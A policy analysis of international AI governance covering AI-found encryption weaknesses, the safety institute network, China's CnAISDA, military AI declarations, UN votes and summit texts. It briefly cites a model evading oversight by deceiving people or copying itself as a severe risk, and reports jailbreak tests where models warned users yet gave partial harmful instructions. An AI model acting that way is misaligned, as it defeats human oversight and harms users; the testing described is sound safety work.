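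Learning of the problem late did less harm to a state outside the circle than not getting the details. The remedy is public, since any government can adopt the American standards and read the NCSC's advice on changing encryption. But a government that does not know which algorithms are weak, or how weak, cannot decide which systems to replace first or how much to spend on replacing them quickly.

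The reactions in Europe fit this. Britain, which knew more, kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, although Whitehouse stressed that the date was not optional. German officials, who are not known to have had the same briefing, did not rule out shortening their deadline, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026). This is only weak evidence, because Germany may have been briefed in private and Britain may have wanted to avoid alarm.

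China is in a harder position. There is no public sign that Washington warned Beijing, through the two countries' new incident channel or otherwise. China is also still choosing its own post-quantum standards. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), it opened an international competition in February 2025 and published 119 proposals in September 2026 for researchers to attack. In a report, researchers in Finland and China credit Chinese AI models with 63 of the weaknesses testers found in the proposals, 25 of them critical. A model from Z.AI, one of the companies in the September advisory, helped find 56.

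Those flaws were in experimental designs, not in encryption already in use, so the Chinese work is not the same discovery. It does suggest that secrecy will not last long. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly note in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. Until someone else finds the weaknesses, the US government knows about flaws in systems that its rivals, and some of its friends, may still be using.

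The problem is worse because the NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. A government that relies on its warning cannot tell whether the agency is meanwhile using the weakness. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the American process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it favours secrecy. Soghoian wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak, and NIST to replace the NSA in speaking for the government. The NSA has since moved in the opposite direction. Soghoian adds that by 7 December, Reuters had reported that the agency had already halted AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed rules for future work.

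Those limits would affect allies as well as rivals. UNN's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ* (2026) cites a Politico report that European experts fear they will depend on American intelligence for knowledge about their own encryption.

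## The international network of AI safety institutes

The ten countries and the EU that agreed to the testing plan at Bletchley decided at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their safety institutes. The institutes launched a network in San Francisco that November. China has never been a member. It had no national institute at first, but in February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched a body that they describe as China's equivalent.

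### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the summit. Leaders met by video on 21 May and ministers met in person on 22 May. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governments agreed on three texts over the two days.

| Text | Date | Signatories | What they planned | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
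| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | 10 countries and the EU | Support safety institutes and cooperation among them | No invitation to the session |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May | The same 10 and the EU | Make testing methods compatible and build a network | No invitation to the session |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Define severe risks and share testing practice | Attended, did not sign |

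The leaders of the ten countries backed closer ties between safety institutes in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Its annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists what the institutes might exchange, including information about models' capabilities and risks, and datasets for testing them. It also sets the aim of a network "among key partners", which left the leaders free to choose the partners.

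The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further than the Bletchley Declaration. Governments planned to work with companies to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. Their two examples of severe risk were a model helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and a model evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to share test datasets and good practice through their institutes.

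Chinese officials, academics and companies attended that day and joined the discussion on safety, according to the UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But the release does not list China as a signatory, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also notes that China attended without joining the agreements. If the hosts offered the text to every government at the meeting, China refused it, six months after signing the Bletchley Declaration.

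Neither side gave a public reason for China not signing in Seoul. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. The references to human rights probably did not deter China, because the Bletchley Declaration had them too. Lacking a safety institute was no obstacle, since Rwanda and Nigeria signed without one. The commitments were somewhat deeper than at Bletchley, but still voluntary. China may have objected to its unequal standing, since the ministers presented their text as building on the previous day's discussions, which China was not invited to join, and China had argued at Bletchley for equal rights among countries.

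### What the members do

The institutes held their first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had signed it but took part only through the EU (Adan, Guest and Araujo, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The United States was the first chair. It also announced more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to NIST's launch fact sheet (2024).

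In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members chose four areas of work:

- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** building common best practices, possibly through joint tests and by sharing the results of tests done at home.
- **Guidance:** finding shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret test results.
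- **Inclusion:** sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development.

Each of these plans is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members have no specific obligations to one another. Three joint tests are the clearest evidence of what the members do together.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | October–November 2024 | Presented in Paris, February 2025 | July 2025 |
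| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | For fraud and leaks, two unnamed models, one larger and closed, one smaller and downloadable |
| Task | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Handling requests in five categories of harm | Acting as agents in tests of fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14, in the knowledge test | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leak tests |
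| Participants | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore, with input from others | All members except the United States | All members except the United States |

In the network's first testing exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same questions and got different scores. On school maths, Singapore's institute measured 89.9 percent accuracy, Britain's 94.8 and America's 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs of the model's answers, and traced the difference to how their programs picked out the final answer and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. In the reading test, the American team had spent more effort on its instructions to the model and got a score almost ten points higher than the British team's. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that these tests were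 probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. That didn't matter much, because the purpose was to learn how to test together.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on the two models, and the members then judged the answers in their own languages. The exercise also used a third model to judge the answers, to test whether software could replace the human judges.

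Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. In some languages, including Mandarin, Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Using software to judge the responses was a reasonable first check, but people still had to review the subtler cases. Each result came from a single run with few human judges, so the findings are only indicative.

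The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Few public tests for agents existed, so the members adapted some written for chatbots, turning a question such as "how can I do this" into an order to do it. They simulated all the tools in the fraud and leak tests to prevent real harm. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks as fairly easy to translate and the tools as harder, because the tools are computer code. The members agreed to follow, as far as possible, the way programmers who speak each language normally write code. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) identifies the EU's AI Office as one of three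 members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

Members do not have an equal say in this work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the second exercise as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis but did not choose the models or define the measures. Kenya's role grew in the third exercise, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks.

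### What passes between members

As far as the public record shows, the institutes have shared little sensitive information in the network's three testing exercises. The first two used models that anyone can download, and much of the test material in all three was already public. The institutes exchanged code and logs in the first exercise, but these concerned school maths and reading. Access (K) and exposure (E) in the joining inequality were therefore both low. Tests of unreleased models, such as the British and American test of Claude, take place under separate agreements.

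Adan and colleagues had advised keeping things this way. They warned that companies might stop giving institutes early access to their models if the results went to ten governments, and that details of a model's design, or of the techniques testers use to bring out its full abilities, could help someone else build a more capable system. They suggested that only institutes whose governments already share intelligence should exchange methods for testing national security risks. When the network launched, the United States also announced its own taskforce for such testing, with experts from the Defense and Energy departments and the NSA.

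The members are still discussing what to share and what to withhold. In July 2026 Canada's institute argued for being open about a test's purpose and methods but withholding cyber datasets, data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, and effective jailbreaks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that argument along with papers from other members. Private exchanges may go further than the published ones.

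### A new name and a changed American position

The United States ran part of the first joint test but did not take part in the other two. The second was presented in Paris three weeks after President Trump took office, so the change of government may explain the US absence. The American institute's founding director resigned soon after the transition, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though it kept many of its functions, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

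In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name, like CAISI's, leaves out "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of testing. Britain became coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same.

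The American reasons for taking part also changed. In 2024, the Commerce and State departments spoke of tackling safety problems together and avoiding a patchwork of national rules. By February 2026, CAISI's stated aim was to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

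Even so, the United States stayed in the network, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. Around the same time, the US government left the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, where China has a nominee. It may prefer a group without China, or officials may have found a group devoted to measurement more useful than a report on risk.

In 2026 the network has mostly produced advice on evaluation methods. In February its members published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start and report enough for others to repeat the test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what information to share among the questions the members left open.

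In July the members of the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests in which software, often another model, grades the answers. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. These are among the tests most directly relevant to catastrophic risk, and the members said they may cover them later, with agents a priority.

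The guide draws heavily on NIST's own draft guidance, so the United States still has a good deal of influence without being the coordinator.

The network still had ten members in July 2026. India was not one of them, although it had announced an institute in January 2025 and hosted the 2026 summit. Rivalry with the United States, as in China's case, therefore can't be the only thing that keeps countries out.

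### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared in public at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, trace its origins to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes. Some well-connected Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart that could talk to those institutes.

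At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. The next month the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, but did not specify which risks it would cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some put up websites claiming to represent one. The result was a coalition, so the government did not have to choose between them.

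Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its best-known figures are Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet; and Yi Zeng, China's nominee on the safety report's panel. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, introduced it publicly in Paris and in a newspaper article.

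CnAISDA can represent China in talks with other institutes and advise the government at home. It does not test models itself, although several of its members do. In June 2025 it had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

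The people behind it seem worried about catastrophic risk. In a document for the Paris event, they called for warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. When France and India announced their institutes the month before, neither mentioned that advanced systems might be hard to control.

China may build a stronger testing body elsewhere in its government. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began work in July 2026 on a safety benchmark for large models that would cover problems such as data leaks and false answers. If officials take over testing, the network's members might do better to deal with them than with CnAISDA.

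### Whether to admit it

There is no public sign that CnAISDA has applied to join the network or that the members have invited it. Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions.

The most practical objection to admitting CnAISDA is its uncertain government standing. The network's mission statement describes the members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". CnAISDA is a coalition, which need not disqualify it, since Canada and France also spread their institutes' work across several organisations. But Fu has said only that it was set up with government support, and it is not clear which ministry, if any, it answers to. If it agreed to a testing standard, the other members could not be sure that any Chinese regulator or company would follow it. It would also have no testers of its own to send.

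The risk of exposure is a weaker objection to the network's work so far, because a Chinese body can already read the guide and download the test questions. It would matter more if members began testing how well agents attack computer systems. Good methods for bringing out a model's hidden abilities help testers, but also anyone who wants to use those abilities. Admitting China early could make members reluctant to start such work in the network.

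The members would also have to trust CnAISDA's constituents. The United States has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations and could also limit contact with CnAISDA. In 2025 some US legislators proposed restricting AI research with China. An American agency that takes part to counter authoritarian influence would find it hard to defend a Chinese seat at home, however harmless the work. This political difficulty looks like the biggest obstacle, although it has little to do with what CnAISDA might learn.

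The argument for admitting China is that it is one of the two leading countries in developing AI, so a common testing standard without it leaves out many of the most capable models. Members can still test Chinese models that anyone can download, and they have tested Western models in Mandarin without China's help. But they can't examine unreleased Chinese models, and they have no regular way to compare methods with the people who test them.

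In the first joint test, friendly institutes that talked every week got school maths results that differed by more than five points until they read one another's code. If American and Chinese testers disagreed about whether a model could help make a weapon, neither side would know whether the difference came from the model or the test settings. A government could also dismiss an alarming result as a rival's propaganda. Common methods would not remove that suspicion, but they would let each side check the result.

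Safety practices can also spread to China without it having a seat in the network. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which include publishing how they measure and limit severe risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign there, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. An industry alliance in China then drew up its own version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues see this as evidence that ideas spread more easily when each country can adopt them in its own interest. Their evidence is about promises, though, and similar promises do not make test results comparable.

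### Options short of full membership

Before CnAISDA existed, Adan and colleagues proposed dividing the network into three tiers. Core members would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares. Associate members would join working groups and see selected material, but would not vote. Observers, who could be companies, universities or individuals, would contribute to particular projects. They suggested either making China an associate member or leaving its government out and admitting specific Chinese institutions as observers, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua's institute for AI governance.

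Observer status suits CnAISDA better because it does not depend on who speaks for the Chinese state. It would also commit the other members to less. But Beijing has publicly emphasised equal standing since Bletchley, and it might see a seat without a vote as an insult. Adan and colleagues recognised that formal tiers could disappoint countries that expected more. A temporary working group with one task and an end date would carry less of that risk, and the members could choose not to repeat it if the cooperation went badly.

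Chinese scientists could join technical workshops without any change in the network's membership. Scientists from governments outside the network attended its San Francisco launch, and companies and civil society groups came to Seoul in 2026. Before the launch, the US commerce secretary had hinted at inviting Chinese scientists. A workshop on reporting test results would let Chinese and American specialists compare approaches without either government conceding anything about status.

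A further step would be shared test protocols, with each side running the same public questions on the same downloadable model, using settings agreed in advance, and then comparing scores and code, as three members did in 2024. The main software for this, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, is already free to use. Singapore would be a natural partner because it has worked with BAAI on probing models for weaknesses. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model or a method it considers sensitive, so the exercise would mostly test whether they can agree on how to measure something harmless.

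## Military AI declarations, 2023 to 2026

Governments have mostly dealt with military AI separately from the civilian summits and the safety institutes. Outside the UN, their main forum has been the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Each of the three summits so far has produced a voluntary text. The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 text, only the United States endorsed the 2024 one, and neither endorsed the 2026 one. The joining inequality would not predict this, because a state should lose very little by endorsing a text that binds nobody and reveals nothing.

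### Who endorsed the three texts

About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reports that the organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and that Israel took part but did not sign the call to action. China signed, although its representative, Jian Tan, told the summit that countries should work through the UN and oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI".

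At the close of the 2023 REAIM summit, the Dutch foreign minister counted more than 60 endorsing countries (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* put the number at 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the safer figure of "more than 50".

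In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported the next text, the Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that China's delegation joined the ministers' discussion but that China chose not to support the text.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed the Pathways to Action on the day (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, and the undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, not including the United States or China.

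### How the wording changed

If states left because the texts became more demanding, the clauses should show it.

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans stay responsible for decisions; human oversight of AI systems | Responsibility can never pass to machines; human judgement and control over the use of force | AI that advises commanders supports human judgement and does not replace it; the degree of human involvement depends on context |
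| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control and involvement in actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Nothing |
| Testing | Adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm | Further talks on rigorous testing protocols | Testing as part of military doctrine and procurement, with certification where appropriate |
| Law | International legal obligations | International law, including human rights law where it applies | The same |
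| Openness between states | Exchange of good practices | Exchange of information; confidence-building measures | Exchange of national policies and review methods; possible visits to facilities; crisis communication |

The wording on testing became firmer with each declaration. In the REAIM (2023) Call to Action, governments observed that hasty adoption was dangerous and that slow adoption could leave a military at a disadvantage. In the REAIM (2024) Blueprint, they committed only to discussing test protocols. The REAIM Pathways to Action would limit each system to the uses for which its makers have tested it, and would add audit trails, incident reports and a named official in each government. But governments only "invite" one another to do these things, often "where appropriate", so the text is still shallow.

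The 2026 text is, if anything, looser on human control than the Seoul text. It omits the phrase "human control" and allows commanders to weigh the operational context, risks and benefits when deciding how much human involvement is appropriate.

The nuclear clause appeared only in the Seoul text. An expert commission set up by the 2023 summit had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS finds the omission from the A Coruña text unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That is a good reason to reject a binding agreement, but it does not explain why the voluntary clause was dropped, because the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had all accepted it in Seoul.

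### Firmer wording or worse relations

China's refusal in Seoul coincided with firmer wording. The nuclear clause probably was not the reason, since two months later Presidents Xi and Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two other passages are more likely to have bothered Beijing. One calls for strong measures to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. China, which is under American export controls, might have read this as a defence of those controls, even though the text promises to protect civilian access. The other passage acknowledges a separate American declaration on military AI that China had not joined. These are guesses from the text, and China's reasons remain unclear.

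The arrival of the Trump administration, the clearest change between the two summits, explains the American refusal better than firmer wording does. The clauses on human control and nuclear weapons had become weaker or disappeared. The reference to human rights law, which American diplomats now opposed, was already in the Seoul text that the United States endorsed. The new clauses on testing were probably not a heavy burden, because the United States takes pride in having had the first military to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons.

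Waldersee's report gives no explanation from Washington or Beijing, but it does suggest why other countries held back. Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where the relationship was heading, had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS also cites fear that the United States might annex Greenland, as well as disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of American technology companies. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Both accounts are plausible, and the drop from 61 to 45 doesn't show how much each contributed, because the text and the politics changed at the same time.

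Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. A voluntary text should reduce that fear, since a state can endorse it without being bound by it. Some fear may remain because critics at home can cite the text against a government that departs from it.

### The American declaration

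The United States had also been gathering support for its own text. At The Hague, its under secretary of state for arms control, Bonnie Jenkins, presented a framework under which AI weapons should involve "appropriate levels of human judgment". Campaigners at Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define "appropriate" and to start negotiating binding law instead.

The United States published the final version, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in November 2023. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but China had not. Jenkins had said that the United States was open to working with any country interested in joining, so China seems to have stayed out by choice rather than been excluded, although a general offer is not a direct invitation.

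South Korean officials said the Seoul Blueprint covered many of the same points as the American declaration, according to ThePrint. That overlap made the Blueprint easy for Washington to endorse, but it may also have led Beijing to see the document as essentially an American text.

### Votes at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote and none has a veto. Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, take this as a sign that states have less developed positions on the wider subject of military AI.

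On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on three resolutions about AI and weapons. The vote totals come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/58, military AI | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining | Against |
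| 80/57, autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 80/23, AI in nuclear command | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Abstained | Against |

Resolution 80/58 did little more than schedule three days of informal talks in Geneva for June 2026. An American diplomat still opposed it in committee, as UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) records. The diplomat said the United States would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" because they would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. But the diplomat also welcomed engagement with other nations outside the UN. REAIM is outside the UN, so the objection does not explain the American refusal in A Coruña three months later.

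Russia objected that the resolution promoted an "exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use. It also criticized non-inclusive formats, naming the REAIM summit first. Russia was not invited to the summit in The Hague, but at the UN it could vote against the ideas that came out of it. Its exclusion explains only part of its vote, because it had other complaints, including that the text exaggerated the risks of military AI.

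Some criticism came from states that were not rivals of the sponsors. Mexico voted for the resolution but disliked the phrase "responsible use" because the wider membership had never agreed on its meaning. It also worried about giving weight to talks among small groups of like-minded countries. India also voted in favour but rejected any obligation under human rights law in armed conflict.

Resolution 80/23 drew much more resistance. In it, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that contain AI. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, which means China, India and Pakistan abstained.

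Britain, France and the United States had all endorsed human control of nuclear decisions in Seoul. But the Seoul clause covered actions critical to a state's own "sovereign decisions", while the Assembly's demand covered whole command systems. Nuclear-armed states may be willing to affirm human control as their own policy but not to accept it as a requirement from others. Neither the United States nor China supported the Assembly's text, though most of the world did.

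### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The United States, China and Russia all take part. An expert group has worked on the subject since 2017.

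The group has spent much of its time on definitions that would decide which weapons a future agreement covers. In 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description. Most other states wanted to drop it, arguing that it could create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property without killing. Most states also supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". But Austria and Pakistan held that the laws of war already require such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance and not an existing legal duty.

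According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the group agreed on a final report in September 2026, and the Dutch foreign minister announced it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report significantly watered down but says a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules.

When the parties met in November to decide what to do next, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the final two days. A binding "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. Around two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected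 to both. By half past three the parties had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and part of the account relies on what delegates said in the corridors.

The final decision, on 21 November, was to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal that year.

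The United States and Russia both resisted binding rules. Løvold says both weakened the draft bit by bit, but attributes the specific objections on the last night to Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The expert group will work by consensus, so either country can still block a binding text in 2028.

States that want a treaty could leave this forum and negotiate one elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the UN. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could be much deeper for its members but would probably not bind the states whose weapons worry them most.

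### What the middle powers kept going

REAIM has no consensus rule, so its hosts could add detail to the 2026 text without the support of Washington or Beijing. The 45 endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye, Pakistan and Ukraine, which has used AI to help choose targets in its war with Russia. If these states follow the text, it could affect how their armies buy and test AI.

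A few middle powers do much of the organizing in all three forums. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits and sponsored both Assembly resolutions on military AI, and a Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the expert group in Geneva. Spain hosted the 2026 summit. Kenya hosted African consultations in 2024 and 2025 (UNIDIR 2026), and UNIDIR, the disarmament research institute, ran a series of regional meetings in 2025.

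The absence of the two rivals did not lead to a deep agreement. The 2026 text reflects only two of the expert commission's five main recommendations. Governments left out the binding agreement on nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, though the last two did not need American or Chinese consent. RSIS suggests that states were wary of the cost of new institutions. By late February it had seen no sign of whether a fourth summit would take place, and it advised any future host to spend less effort on outcome documents and more on putting the existing ones into practice.

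## Paris, New Delhi and the UN dialogue: broad membership, few commitments

The AI summits grew quickly after Bletchley Park. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at 100 at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris in February 2025 and 600,000 in New Delhi a year later, when India opened the summit to the public. The number of countries endorsing the closing text rose from 28 to 58 and then to about 90, but governments wrote less and less about the dangers that had prompted the first summit. China endorsed all three texts, while the United States refused to endorse the one from Paris.

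### Paris: China signed, the United States and Britain refused

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The copy of the closing statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs, one more than that copy lists, so one may have signed late.

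The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed an earlier promise to start a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI at the UN.

The Paris signatories promised much less on safety. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments from them. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as false or manipulated content. In Seoul, 27 countries had planned to bring proposals to the next summit on when a model's risks become severe, but the Paris statement contains none.

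Britain said it agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the "harder questions around national security", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to tell what the government disagreed with. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

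The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing, the Law Gazette reports. According to CSIS, it reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity and diversity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* treats the objection to inclusivity and diversity as widespread speculation. The signatories used "inclusive" repeatedly and listed gender equality among the matters that global discussions should cover, but they mentioned diversity only in connection with languages and the range of AI developers and products.

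Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and he attacked heavy regulation. But the statement contained very little about safety, so the United States more likely refused to sign because of the passages on coordinating AI governance through the UN and other international bodies. China's signature probably had little influence on the decision, because a year later the United States endorsed a text alongside China, Russia and Iran.

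Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also attended Bletchley but are missing from the Canadian list. RUSI's account of the day says that several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign, but does not name them.

### New Delhi: all three major powers endorsed

India published the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February 2026, the day after its summit ended. At publication, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). By 12 March the total was about 91. An undated list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

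The list includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, so governments with very bad relations endorsed the same text. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, is absent, but the list does not show whether India invited it.

The declaration addresses safety in one of its seven thematic sections, "Secure and Trusted AI". In that section, governments agreed that secure and robust AI helps to build trust and bring economic benefits, and added that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognised industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation as ways to achieve this. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration.

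It contains no binding steps either, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times. Governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives, such as the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. This wording obliges nobody to join them. The governments end by saying they remain committed to their "shared aspirations", but set no deadline or means of checking progress.

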